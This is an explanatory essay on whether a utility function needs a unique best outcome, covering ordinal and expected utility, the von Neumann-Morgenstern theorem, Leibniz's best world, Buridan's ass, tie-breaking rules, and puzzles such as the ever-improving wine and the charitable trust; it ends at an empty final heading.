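# Whether a utility function needs a unique best outcome, and what a single real number keeps of an agent's preferences

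## What a utility function is, and what it does not require

In decision theory and economics, a utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a real number, so that one outcome gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. An outcome, or world state, is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent's preferences depend on. The definition does not require a best outcome, and if there is one, other outcomes can tie with it.

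A person who always wants more money has a utility function, such as the amount of money she has, but no best outcome. A person who cares about nothing also has a utility function, because assigning the number 7 to every outcome matches her preferences exactly. Every outcome is best for her, since none is better than any other.

A utility function does not require a best outcome, though it is easy to think it does. Economists call an agent with a utility function a "utility maximiser", a loose term that sounds as though there must be a maximum for the agent to reach. Many textbook proofs of the central theorem about utility also begin by choosing a best outcome and a worst one, but they need the best outcome only as a reference point for the utility scale.

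### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists usually start from preferences and introduce numbers later. They write x ≽ y to mean that outcome x is at least as good as outcome y for the agent. The agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and is indifferent between them (x ~ y) when both hold. Lecture slides from Columbia University set out the usual conditions on the relation ≽. It is complete when, for any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive when x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z.

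Both conditions are stronger than they look. Completeness excludes an agent who cannot rank two very different holidays but does not find them equally good. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015), a set of course notes, illustrates the strength of transitivity with a person who is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by no more than a tiny amount, such as a cent. She is indifferent between nothing and one cent, between one cent and two, and so on, so transitivity makes her indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

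A utility function u represents a preference relation when, for every pair of outcomes, x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* gives this definition, which has no further conditions. Only a complete and transitive relation can have a utility function, because any two real numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. If the set of outcomes is finite, every complete and transitive relation has a utility function, which can be built by giving each outcome the number of outcomes it is at least as good as. With infinitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive relation may have no utility function, as with an agent who puts any gain in safety, however small, before any gain in money.

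So far, the numbers give only the order in which the agent ranks the outcomes. If u represents the agent's preferences, so do 2u, u³, and any other transformation of u that keeps the outcomes in the same order. Economists call this ordinal utility. An outcome with utility 10 is better than one with utility 5, but the numbers don't mean it is twice as good.

### Maximum, supremum and the set of best outcomes

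The maximum, supremum and argmax of a utility function are easy to confuse. The maximum is the highest utility of any available outcome. The supremum is the smallest number that no available outcome's utility exceeds, whether or not any outcome reaches it. If utilities have no upper limit, the supremum is infinite. The argmax is the set of best outcomes, meaning every available outcome with maximum utility. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, illustrates the difference between maximum and argmax with three actions worth 3, 5 and 5. The maximum is the number 5, and the argmax is the set of the two actions worth 5.

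Very simple utility functions produce every combination that matters:

| Utility function | Available outcomes | Supremum | Maximum | Best outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) = x | all numbers from 0 to 1, including 1 | 1 | 1 | x = 1 alone |
| u(x) = x | all numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 | 1 | none | none |
| u(x) = x | all non-negative numbers | infinite | none | none |
| u(x) = 7 | any non-empty set | 7 | 7 | all of them |

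On the second line, for any x below 1, the point halfway between x and 1 is also available and is better. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, but a better option always remains. On the third line, x + 1 is better than x. Mathematicians can still work with such cases. *Automating the Search for Small Hard Examples to Approximation Algorithms* (2025) treats the maximum as non-existent whenever no option reaches the supremum, and replaces the missing argmax with infinite sequences of options whose values never fall.

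The second and third lines of the table can describe the same preferences. Replacing u(x) = x on the non-negative numbers with x/(1 + x) keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the new function represents the same preferences, but its values stay below 1 and its supremum is 1. With ordinal utility, an order-preserving relabelling can therefore change whether the utility function has an upper bound, but it cannot create or remove a best outcome.

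Whether there is a best outcome depends on which outcomes are available, and people have preferences about many things they cannot choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the presidency in 2008, that Apple stock double, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, though he could choose none of these. An agent can have a best available outcome without a best conceivable one, or the reverse. Someone who always wants more money has no best conceivable amount, but if she must pick one of three envelopes holding 20, 50 and 100 dollars, her best available outcome is 100 dollars. Conversely, an agent with u(x) = x on the numbers from 0 to 1 has a best conceivable outcome, x = 1, but if only that outcome is unavailable, the agent has no best available one.

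Whether there is a best choice therefore depends on the menu as well as the utility function. The standard model of choice also allows for several best choices. The Columbia slides define what an agent chooses from a menu as the set of all options on it that are at least as good as every other option on it. The utility function does not determine which member of that set the agent picks.

### What guarantees a best outcome, and what guarantees only one

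The simplest case in which an option with maximum utility must exist is a menu with a finite number of options and at least one. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) leaves the proof as an exercise. The agent can go through the options in turn, keeping the best so far, and the one it holds at the end of the list has maximum utility.

With infinitely many options the list need not end, and the usual guarantee of a best option is Karl Weierstrass's extreme value theorem, which places one condition on the menu and another on the utility function. The menu must be compact. For sets of real numbers or of points in ordinary space, this means closed and bounded. A set is closed if every convergent sequence of its members has its limit in the set, and bounded if it does not stretch to infinity. The numbers from 0 to 1, with both ends included, are compact. Without the 1, the set is not closed,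 because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converges to a point outside it. The non-negative numbers are closed but not bounded. The second and third lines of the table therefore fail the compactness condition in different ways.

The utility function must be upper semicontinuous, which roughly means that it may jump up at a point but may not drop there. For example, let the menu be the numbers from 0 to 1, both included, and let u(x) = x everywhere except at 1, where u(1) = 0. The menu is compact, but it has no best outcome, because utility climbs towards 1 as x approaches 1 and then drops to 0 at x = 1. If u(1) = 2 instead, utility jumps up at x = 1, and that outcome is best. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) defines upper semicontinuity exactly, requiring that for every number r, the outcomes with utility below r form an open set. A set is open if, around each of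 its points, it contains every outcome in the menu that is close enough to that point.

The proof needs the general form of compactness, which *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) states: whenever a collection of open sets covers the menu, finitely many of those sets cover it. Suppose that no option reaches the supremum s.

1. Every option then has utility below some number r that is itself below s. So the sets "all options with utility below r", one for each r below s, cover the whole menu.
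2. Upper semicontinuity makes each of these sets open, and compactness lets finitely many of them do the covering.
3. Those finitely many sets have a largest r among them, and every option has utility below it. But then s was not the smallest number that no utility exceeds, which is a contradiction.

The conditions are sufficient and not necessary. A constant utility function has best outcomes on any non-empty menu, compact or not.

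The usual condition for uniqueness is that the utility function is strictly quasi-concave on a convex menu, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A function is strictly quasi-concave when every point strictly between two different points has a higher value than the worse of the two. If two different options tied for best, any point between them would be on the menu and have higher utility than either, so neither would be best. The condition therefore rules out ties for best, but it doesn't guarantee that a best option exists. *The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022) allows for strictly quasi-concave functions that have a supremum but no maximum. One such function is u(x) = x on the numbers below 1.

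A shopping problem shows both conditions at work. A shopper has 10 to spend on two goods that each cost 1 per unit, and can buy any amounts x and y that are not negative and add up to at most 10. The affordable bundles form a triangle, edges included, which is compact and convex. Suppose first that her utility is the square root of xy, so that she wants the goods together. Spending everything is best, which leaves y = 10 − x, and then xy = x(10 − x) = 25 − (x − 5)². That peaks at x = 5 and nowhere else. The bundle (5, 5) has utility 5, while (4, 6) has only about 4.9. (Strict quasi-concavity holds here wherever both amounts are positive, and a bundle that lacks one of the goods has utility 0, so it is not in the running.)

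Now suppose her utility is x + y, as it might be for two brands of the same flour. The budget line then has infinitely many best bundles, including (0, 10), (5, 5) and (9, 1), all with utility 10. A mixture of two best bundles is only as good as they are, so strict quasi-concavity fails. Without the budget, neither shopper has a best bundle, because both prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1), (3, 3) to (2, 2), and so on.

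### Gambles and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Ordinal utility is enough for choices between certain outcomes, but for gambles the distances between the numbers also matter. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses the example of three holiday destinations, with utility 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village. Utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 would give the same ranking. Suppose the traveller must choose between Rome for certain and a coin toss between Paris and the village. The coin toss has an average utility of 0.5, which is worse than Rome if Rome's utility is 0.7 and better if it is 0.4.

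Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call such a gamble a lottery, which is a list of finitely many prizes with probabilities that add up to 1. A raffle ticket that wins a car with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing is a lottery, and so is a prize received for certain. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. According to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, an ordinal representation requires only that the numbers for lotteries follow the agent's order of preference, while an expected utility representation also requires each lottery's number to equal this weighted average of the numbers for its prizes.

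Not every ranking of lotteries has that form. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* first appeared in 1944, found conditions under which one does. These are now usually stated as four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity, as before, but applied to lotteries.

Continuity requires that, for any three prizes with a ≻ b ≻ c, there is some probability strictly between 0 and 1 at which the agent is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery that yields a with that probability and c otherwise. Independence requires the agent to rank two lotteries p and q the same way after each is mixed with the same lottery r in the same proportion, so that the agent faces p (or q) with probability α and r otherwise.

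Osborne and Rubinstein describe a pessimist who violates both continuity and independence. She judges a lottery by the worst prize it might yield. Given a ≻ b ≻ c, she prefers b for certain to any lottery with even a slight chance of c, so no lottery between a and c leaves her indifferent to b, and continuity fails. Independence requires her to prefer a lottery that yields a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4 to b for certain, since a ≻ b. But she is indifferent, because the worst prize is b either way.

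Many people who are not pessimists also violate independence. Osborne and Rubinstein report how 7,932 students answered two questions. The first offers a choice between $4,000 with probability 0.2 and $3,000 with probability 0.25. The second offers a choice between $4,000 with probability 0.8 and $3,000 for certain. Each lottery in the first question is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of playing the corresponding lottery in the second, so independence requires a person with strict preferences to choose the larger prize both times or the smaller prize both times. About 51% of the students did so. Another 44% chose the $4,000 gamble in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. Osborne and Rubinstein include themselves in this group and see nothing wrong with the pattern. The theorem is therefore better read as an account of one orderly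 kind of preference than as a description of how people choose.

By the theorem, when there are finitely many prizes, an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four conditions exactly when there is a utility function on the prizes whose expected value reproduces the ranking. That function is unique up to scale and zero point. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki give this as a formula, in which if u represents the ranking, u′ also does if and only if u′ = βu + γ for some positive β. For example, multiplying the holiday utilities by 4 and adding 1 changes Paris, Rome and the village from 1, 0.7 and 0 to 5, 3.8 and 1, but leaves every choice between lotteries the same. Cubing the utilities would change some of those choices, although it is harmless for ordinal utility.

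### Why the proofs mention a best outcome

The standard proof does start from a best prize M and a worst prize m. Osborne and Rubinstein proceed as follows.

1. If the agent is indifferent between M and m, she is indifferent between all lotteries, and the number 0 for every prize will do.
2. Otherwise, for each prize z, continuity supplies a probability v(z) at which the agent is indifferent between z for certain and a lottery that yields M with probability v(z) and m otherwise. Independence makes her prefer a higher chance of M to a lower one, so only one such probability exists. It becomes the utility of z. M gets 1 and m gets 0.
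3. In any lottery, independence lets each prize give way to its equivalent gamble between M and m, without any change in how good the lottery is. What remains is a single gamble between M and m, and the chance of M in it is exactly the expected utility of the original lottery.

Suppose a lottery yields Paris with probability 0.3, Rome with probability 0.5 and the village with probability 0.2. Rome is as good as a 0.7 chance of Paris with the village otherwise, so the lottery is as good as a 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 chance of Paris with the village otherwise. Rome for certain is slightly better, at 0.7.

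Paris and the village fix where 1 and 0 are on the scale, as boiling and freezing water fix two points on a thermometer. If another city tied with Paris for best, either could be M and the numbers would be the same. M exists because a finite list of prizes always has at least one best prize, as the Helsinki notes state at the start of their proof, and the four conditions alone do not guarantee that M exists.

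Denti proves a simplified version of a theorem that I. N. Herstein and John Milnor published in 1953, first assuming that there is a best and a worst alternative, and then dropping that assumption. To drop it, he takes any two alternatives that the agent does not find equally good, and gives the better one 1 and the worse one 0. These reference points need not be the best or worst alternatives. To find the utility of another alternative z, he takes a stretch of the preference order wide enough to contain z and both reference points. That stretch has a top and a bottom, so the earlier proof applies inside it, and he can rescale the resulting numbers so that the reference points have 1 and 0 again. Any other such stretch would give z the same number, because the two reference points fix the scale. Every alternative lies in some such stretch, so every alternative gets a utility.

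An alternative z that is better than both reference points has a utility above 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting the better reference point for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of z and the worse reference point otherwise. Since the worse reference point has utility 0, a quarter of z's utility equals 1, so z has utility 4. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of z is only one in a thousand, z has utility 1,000. The construction sets no upper limit on utility and doesn't require a best alternative.

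Two of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples show that an agent can satisfy the four conditions and have no best outcome, or have several that tie for best. One agent ranks lotteries of money by the average amount, with the amount as her utility. If every non-negative amount is a possible prize, she has no best outcome. Another agent sorts prizes into good and bad and cares only about the total chance of a good one. Her utility is 1 for each good prize and 0 for each bad one, so all the good prizes tie for best.

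The utility functions x and x/(1 + x) represent the same preferences over certain outcomes, but different preferences over lotteries. For example, an agent might choose between 1 for certain and a coin toss between 4 and nothing. With utility x, the toss is worth 2 and the certain 1 is worth 1, so she takes the toss. With utility x/(1 + x), the toss is worth 0.4 and the certain 1 is worth 0.5, so she declines it. Once gambles are included, whether utility has an upper limit is a real fact about the agent that affects what she would risk. It becomes especially important for gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, which Osborne and Rubinstein's definition leaves out.

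The theorem also leaves open what the outcomes are. They may be snapshots of the world at a single moment, or whole histories. Suppose an agent pays a little to swap A for B, a little more to swap B for C, and then pays again to get back to A. If A, B and C are the outcomes, her preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity and no utility function represents them. If the outcomes are histories, she may rank a history of paid swapping above one of staying put, and that preference need not be circular. When outcomes are whole histories, almost any behavior fits some utility function. It is therefore an additional assumption that an agent has a utility function over momentary states, and it is false of anyone who also cares how those states came about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's rule that the description of an outcome must include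 "everything that matters to the agent". For a person who minds whether she got her house by paying for it or by fraud, the description must include how she got it.

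## Two equally good best outcomes: Buridan's ass and Leibniz's best world

The best-known argument that there is exactly one best outcome comes from theology. In his *Theodicy* of 1710, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God surveyed all possible worlds and created the best of them. He used "world" to mean everything that ever exists, at every time and place, so each of his worlds is a complete outcome. He pictured the worlds as a pyramid with a single best world at the apex and no base, because every world has worse ones below it.

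Leibniz put only one world there because of the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing happens without a reason why it happens this way and not otherwise. He applied the principle to ties in letters to Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher who defended Isaac Newton's views. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, Leibniz considers two things that cannot exist together, are equally good, and have no advantage over each other, and he concludes that God will produce neither. The argument for a single best world then runs as follows.

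1. God does nothing without a sufficient reason.
2. The only sufficient reason for creating one world rather than another is that it is better.
3. Suppose two worlds tied for best. God would have no sufficient reason to create either one rather than the other, so he would create neither.
4. He would not create a worse world instead, because he would have a reason to prefer either of the two. So he would create nothing.
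5. But there is a world, so no two worlds tie for best.

Leibniz also held that God would have created nothing if there were no best world at all. Together, the two claims imply that there is exactly one best world.

A ranking of worlds can have a tie for best. Suppose there are only four possible worlds, A, B, C and D, with utilities 3, 7, 7 and 5. The ranking is complete and transitive, and B and C tie for best. The tie is a problem only because of the first two steps of Leibniz's argument, which concern what God needs in order to act.

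According to Strickland in *God's problem of multiple choice*, the young Immanuel Kant granted that there is a world than which none is better, but saw that two worlds might be equally perfect. He tried to rule this out by equating a world's perfection with the amount of reality in it. He argued that two different worlds always differ in that amount, because one must contain something the other lacks. If he was right, no two worlds could have the same utility, so the best world would be unique. Strickland replies that two worlds might differ only in the location of one pebble, in which case neither contains more than the other. Kant also overlooks the possibility that two worlds each contain something the other lacks, in equal amounts.

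### Buridan's ass

A hungry ass stands midway between two equal bales of hay. It has no reason to go to one rather than the other, so it stays put and starves. The story is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century rector of the University of Paris, though Odorowski (2025), in *Leibniz i Clarke*, attributes the link between Buridan and the ass to Pierre Bayle. Bayle's *Historical and Critical Dictionary* first appeared in 1697.

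Strickland quotes Leibniz's two answers. Leibniz said that the ass would starve if the case were possible, but that it is impossible because no plane drawn lengthwise through the middle of the ass could cut the universe into two matching halves. Something inside or outside the animal, perhaps too slight to notice, will always incline it to one side. Leibniz thought the same was true of people. Similarly, he told Clarke about a gentleman who searched all over the garden of Herrenhausen for two leaves exactly alike and found none.

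Two leaves may be equally good even if no two are exactly alike. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, points out that the weights in the story of Buridan's ass are preferences, and that adding a trace of matter to one option need not change its utility. One of two soup cans on a shelf may be a milligram heavier than the other without the shopper caring. Even if someone told her the weights to many decimal places, the cans would be tied once she stopped caring about further decimals.

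Something may still tip the shopper without her knowledge. The social theorist Jon Elster suggests that one option may catch the eye. Champagne objects that a hidden influence turns a case of perfect balance into an ordinary preference. That seems too strong, because a hidden cause can explain which can she takes without breaking the tie in her preferences. Sunlight on the left-hand can may cause her to reach for it without making her like it any better. If another customer took it first, she would be just as content with the right-hand one.

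### Picking and choosing

The theologian al-Ghazali discussed the same problem some two centuries before Buridan, using the example of a man who faces two equally tempting dates. Champagne reports that al-Ghazali concluded that choosing must involve a capacity to differentiate between two similar things. "Choice without Preference" (1959), by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, traces the history of such cases. In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named al-Ghazali's capacity *picking*. In their terms, a person picks when she takes one of several options between which she is indifferent, and *chooses* when she takes an option because she prefers it. Their standard example of picking was the supermarket shelf.

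An agent faced with the four worlds chooses B and C over A and D, then picks between B and C. The utility function settles only the choosing. Elster describes a way to eliminate the picking. A person who is indifferent between a red umbrella and a blue one, but prefers both to a raincoat, can treat the umbrellas as a single option, "an umbrella", which is then uniquely best. Champagne objects that the person still sees the different colours and is still indifferent between two things. He is right that grouping the umbrellas doesn't help her act, because "an umbrella" only names the set of best outcomes and she has to take a particular one.

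Leibniz would say that she cannot, since an agent with no reason to prefer one option has no reason to act. In *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply*, Clarke answers that this treats an agent like a pair of scales, which cannot move when the weights are equal. He says an agent may have "very good reason to act" even if it is indifferent between the ways of acting. He imagines God placing two equal cubes of matter, one behind the other. There may be good reasons for both cubes to exist, and one has to be in front, though neither order is better.

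Strickland develops the point by counting "neither" as a third option. Suppose each bale is worth 7 to the ass and starvation is worth 0. The ass has an equally strong reason to eat from either bale rather than starve, but no reason to choose one bale over the other. Now suppose, as Leibniz does, that whatever the ass does must have a reason in its favour against every alternative. Eating from either bale fails this requirement because the ass has no reason to prefer it to the other, and starving fails because both bales are better. The ass must do one of the three, so it cannot meet the requirement, and the requirement gives it no reason to stand still.

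Leibniz could accept this and conclude that such ties never occur. The principle of sufficient reason would then restrict what agents can value equally, and a shopper who doesn't care which of several cans she gets is evidence against that restriction. Strickland notes that a world would exist if there were a single best one, but also if there were several and God could choose one of them, so the existence of a world doesn't show that there are no ties.

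The reply depends on "neither" being worse than the tied options, as Rescher's version of the date story assumes. The man can take neither date and get nothing, or he can get a date by using a procedure that favours one or by choosing at random. Rescher recommends choosing at random, since it brings the same reward without favouring one date for no reason. Strickland counters with a gunman who asks his victim whether to shoot him through the left temple or the right, and who will fire only if he gets an answer. The victim should refuse to answer. Both verdicts follow from ranking "neither" with the other options, since it is the worst of the three for the man with the dates and the best for the gunman's victim.

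### Fixed and random ways to break a tie

An agent can also leave the pick between B and C to a lottery. If the lottery yields B with probability p and C otherwise, its expected utility is 7p + 7(1 − p) = 7, whatever p is. A coin toss is as good as B for certain, and so is a lottery that yields B nine times in ten. Any chance of a worse world lowers the figure. With probability 0.9 of B and 0.1 of D, for example, it is 6.3 + 0.5 = 6.8. Two best worlds therefore give the agent infinitely many best lotteries, one for each value of p from 0 to 1. (Strict quasi-concavity fails here, as it did for the two brands of flour.)

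The simplest way to break a tie is a fixed rule. Whether a robot can choose between equally good options depends on its program. Strickland imagines a robot programmed to approach haystacks, with instruments exact enough to detect that two of them are equally far away, and supposes that it would approach neither. This happens if the robot moves only when one option is strictly better than all the others. But suppose it goes through the list A, B, C, D and switches only to a strictly better option. It starts with A, switches to B, and keeps B to the end. If it also switches to equally good options, it ends with C. Either program leads the robot to a world with utility 7. When there is a single best option, all three programs lead to it, so their results differ only in a tie.

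The philosopher Otto Neurath offered an earlier defence of random selection, calling the drawing of lots an "auxiliary motive" that helps people who cannot make up their minds. Strickland reports Leibniz's objection to random selection. Before tossing a coin, someone must decide whether heads stands for B or for C. There is no reason for either assignment, so that decision seems to need another coin toss, and so on without end. Strickland avoids this regress with a device that selects an option directly, such as a lottery machine containing the two dates themselves. If God had ten equally good devices of this kind, he could run all ten and pool the results, and run them again if no world came out ahead.

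None of this is necessary if Clarke is right. An agent with a reason to toss a coin can assign heads to either option, because both assignments serve the purpose equally well. The regress starts only if every pick needs a reason that favours it over its equals, which Clarke denies.

Rescher also accepts one fixed rule, always taking the option mentioned first, because the order of mention is random anyway. Strickland thinks this rule would not work for a God who sees all possible worlds at once, since none of them comes first. A shopper, however, can take the nearest can.

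The fixed rule and the coin give the same average utility. If an agent faces the same four worlds a hundred times, a rule that favours B yields B every time, while a fair coin yields B about fifty times and C about fifty times. The average utility is 7 either way. But other people can predict what a fixed rule will select, and a coin gives two people who want the same seat an equal chance of it. If the agent cares about such differences, how it made the selection is part of the outcome, and the two methods may no longer have equal utility.

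### Ties under small changes in utility

A tie can look like a freak coincidence that the slightest disturbance would remove. If C came with a bonus of one cent, an agent who values money would strictly prefer it to B. (If a small bonus makes no difference to such an agent, the two options may not have been equally good in the first place.)

Random disturbances have the same effect. Suppose we add a separate random amount, chosen uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, to the utility of each of the four worlds. B and C stay tied only if they receive exactly the same amount, and the probability of that is zero. On a graph with B's new utility on one axis and C's on the other, the possible results fill a square, and the ties lie on its diagonal, which has no area.

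The same holds for every other pair of worlds. Four worlds form six pairs, each with probability zero of a tie, so the probability of any tie is zero. This is true for any finite number of worlds n, because they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and a finite sum of zeros is zero. Mathematicians say that the ties disappear *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1, although a tie remains logically possible. D cannot overtake B or C, because it starts 2 below them and no change exceeds 0.01. The new best world is therefore B or C, each with probability one half.

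This argument assumes that the utility of each world varies separately from the others. This fails when an agent cares about only some features of the world. Suppose an agent cares only about its wealth, which can be low, middling or high, with utilities 3, 5 and 7. Suppose also that a pebble can lie in any of 1,000 places. The world then has 3,000 possible states, and the 1,000 with high wealth tie for best. Slightly raising the utility of high wealth, say to 7.004, raises all 1,000 equally, so they remain tied.

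Changing each of the 3,000 utilities separately would almost surely break these ties, but the new utilities would describe a different agent, one that cares where the pebble lies. Exact ties are therefore improbable when each outcome's utility varies independently, and common when utility depends on a few features of a detailed world. Leaving the pebble out of the descriptions would reduce the 3,000 states to three outcomes, one of them best. But the pebble would still have to lie somewhere, just as the person with two umbrellas has to carry either the red one or the blue one.

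## Outcomes that can always be improved: the ever-better wine and Satan's apple

An agent may have several best options that tie, or no best option because every option has a better alternative. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock gave an example of the second case. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but his EverBetter Wine never stops improving. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes him asking when we should drink it.

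Suppose the owner of the bottle is immortal, never tires of wine and doesn't mind waiting. Whichever day she opens the bottle, she would have done better to open it a day later, so every day she has a reason to wait. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine, which is the worst outcome. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, calls such choices EverBetter Problems.

She ranks "never" lowest, then day 1, then day 2, and so on. This ranking is complete and transitive, as utility theory requires, and many utility functions represent it, but it is hard to say what she should do.

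### How close to the supremum?

The table gives two possible utility functions for the owner, where n is the day on which she opens the bottle.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 1,000 | Never | Supremum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, u(n) = 1 − 1/n | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | −1 | 1 |
| Unbounded, u(n) = n | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | infinite |

Neither function has a maximum. Like x and x/(1 + x), they differ only in how much risk the owner would take for a later day. Suppose she can drink the wine on day 100 for certain, or gamble on a later day with a 1% risk of never drinking it. With the bounded function, the gamble is worth less than 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, however late the day, so she chooses day 100, which is worth 0.99. With the unbounded function, she would accept even a 99% risk if the day were late enough. For example, a 1% chance of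 day 20,000 is worth 200, while day 100 is worth 100.

With the bounded function, the owner can sensibly choose an ε-optimal day in place of a best one. An option is ε-optimal when its utility is within ε (epsilon), a small positive number, of the supremum, so no other option is better by more than ε. With ε = 0.01, every day from day 100 onwards is ε-optimal, and with ε = 0.001, every day from day 1,000 onwards is. An ε-optimal option always exists when the supremum s is finite, because some option's utility must then exceed s − ε.

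The unbounded function has no finite supremum. Day 1,000,000 is far better than day 10, but day 2,000,000 is a million units better still. For any day and any ε, some later day is better by more than ε, so no day is ε-optimal.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, make the same distinction using an offer from God to let you live for any finite time you choose. If your utility rises with the length of your life but has an upper bound, they think "pick a large number" is useful advice, though vague. If your utility is proportional to the length of your life, they think no such advice is available unless someone stipulates a threshold. Otherwise you can only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two.

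Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, stipulates a threshold. Where expected utility has an upper bound but no maximum, he permits any act whose expected utility is within a tiny fraction of a unit of the least upper bound. Where it has no upper bound, he permits any act whose expected utility is at least some very large number. The second rule justifies a choice much less well, because an owner who opens the wine on day 1,000,000 has passed up later days that are better by billions of units, while one who comes within 0.001 of the least upper bound has given up almost nothing.

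The size of a unit is also arbitrary. If the owner multiplied all her utilities by 1,000, day 1,000 would pass a threshold of a million. An ε is just as arbitrary until the agent defines it as a fraction of the gap between two outcomes. In the bounded case, 0.01 is half a percent of the gap between "never" and the supremum, and half a percent of that gap is the same difference in utility on any scale. A percentage of the supremum itself would still depend on the scale, because the zero point is arbitrary too. Kowalczyk compares it to setting a thermostat to 30% of water's boiling temperature, which is 30 degrees in Celsius but 63.6 degrees in Fahrenheit, or about 17.5 degrees Celsius.

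### A charitable trust and a number-choosing game

Arntzenius and colleagues mention Landesman's realistic 1995 variant of these puzzles, about a charitable trust. The longer the trustees invest the money, the more good they can do with it, but they do no good if they never spend it.

Suppose the trust holds 1 million, its investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, and it costs 1,000 to help one person. The trustees can help 1,000 people today, about 11,500 in fifty years, or about 131,500 in a hundred. Real trustees might stop waiting because they expect to run out of people to help, or because they fear losing the money. But the risk of loss justifies spending now only if it is large enough. If the trust has a 6% chance each year of losing everything, waiting a year multiplies the expected number of people helped by 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987, so the trustees should spend the money now. If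 the chance is 4%, the factor is 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008. Waiting another year is then always better on average, although a trust that keeps waiting will almost surely lose everything eventually.

An online essay, *The Number Choosing Game*, removes time from the problem. A player names any finite number and receives that much utility, and the game ends. Whatever number the player names, a larger one would have been better. The author defines perfect rationality as the ability to maximise utility, and concludes that no perfectly rational agent can exist in this game. When a reader blamed this result on unbounded utility, the author offered a second version in which players may name any number below 100. A player who says 99.9 would have done better to say 99.99. Speaking for longer carries no penalty, but a player who never finishes speaking gets nothing.

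The same essay describes a game with coins. The player starts with 100 units of utility and decides in advance how often to toss a fair coin. Each head triples her utility, and a single tail reduces it to zero. Each extra toss multiplies her expected utility by 3/2, so ten tosses give an expected utility of about 5,767, although her chance of keeping anything is 1 in 1,024. If she commits to tossing for ever, she will lose everything with probability 1, because a tail will eventually come up.

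### Is any choice permissible?

Decision theorists often assume that an agent may choose an option only if no available option is better. No day for opening the wine meets that condition, and neither does never opening it. Kowalczyk is inclined to call the choice a *rational dilemma*, in which every option is irrational. He attributes the problem to the set of options, which is not compact. The amounts 1, 2, 3 and so on have no best member, but if the set also included an infinite amount, the agent could choose that.

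Kowalczyk supports this view with an offer of days in Paradise. A visitor may name any finite number of days, free of charge. Whatever number n she names, someone then offers her n + 1 days for a small fee. A day in Paradise is worth more to her than the fee, so she pays, although she could have had the n + 1 days for nothing a moment earlier. He blames the assumption that some first answer was permissible. The example adds less support than it seems to, because the visitor still ends up better off than she would have been with n days. Her only loss is that she could have had more, which would have been true whatever she did.

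Calling every choice irrational also fails to distinguish opening the wine on day 1 from waiting a thousand years. Arntzenius and colleagues propose a ranking on which waiting is more rational, although no choice is fully rational.

Other philosophers think that some of these choices are permissible. Nobody can obey an instruction to choose the best when there is no best, so failing to do so is not a fault. Strickland's answer to Buridan's ass had the same form, but the ass can take either bale without losing anything. Whichever day the owner of the wine chooses, some other day would have been better.

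Kowalczyk reports that the philosopher Michael Slote drew this lesson and proposed that an agent may take any option that is good enough. But a fixed standard does not cover every case. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, imagines an agent whose standard is 77 dollars and who may fill in a cheque for any amount from 0 up to but not including 77. No amount meets her standard and none is best, so the standard doesn't help her choose. An ε-optimal choice works here, since with ε set at one cent she may write any amount from 76.99 upwards. When the amounts have no upper limit, only the fixed standard, of the two, gives an answer.

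A third response is that the puzzles are badly posed. *Paradoxes and infinity* (John Q, 2004) starts from the premise that we are finite creatures in a finite universe. It argues that a problem is set up wrongly if something holds for every finite n but the opposite holds in the infinite case. The wine puzzle fits that description, because waiting one more day is an improvement for every finite n, but waiting forever is a disaster.

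The puzzle often disappears if the owner is mortal. Suppose she has unbounded utility but a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day. Her expected utility from planning to open the bottle on day n is n × 0.9999ⁿ, which is equally high on days 9,999 and 10,000 and lower on every other day. Such risks don't always remove the puzzle, as the trust with a 4% risk of loss shows. Arntzenius and colleagues refuse to exclude infinite cases from decision theory because they regard such a ban as ad hoc. The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions don't exclude them either. If we have to give something up, it is the rule that a rational agent must take a best option.

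### Creating a world when there is no best one

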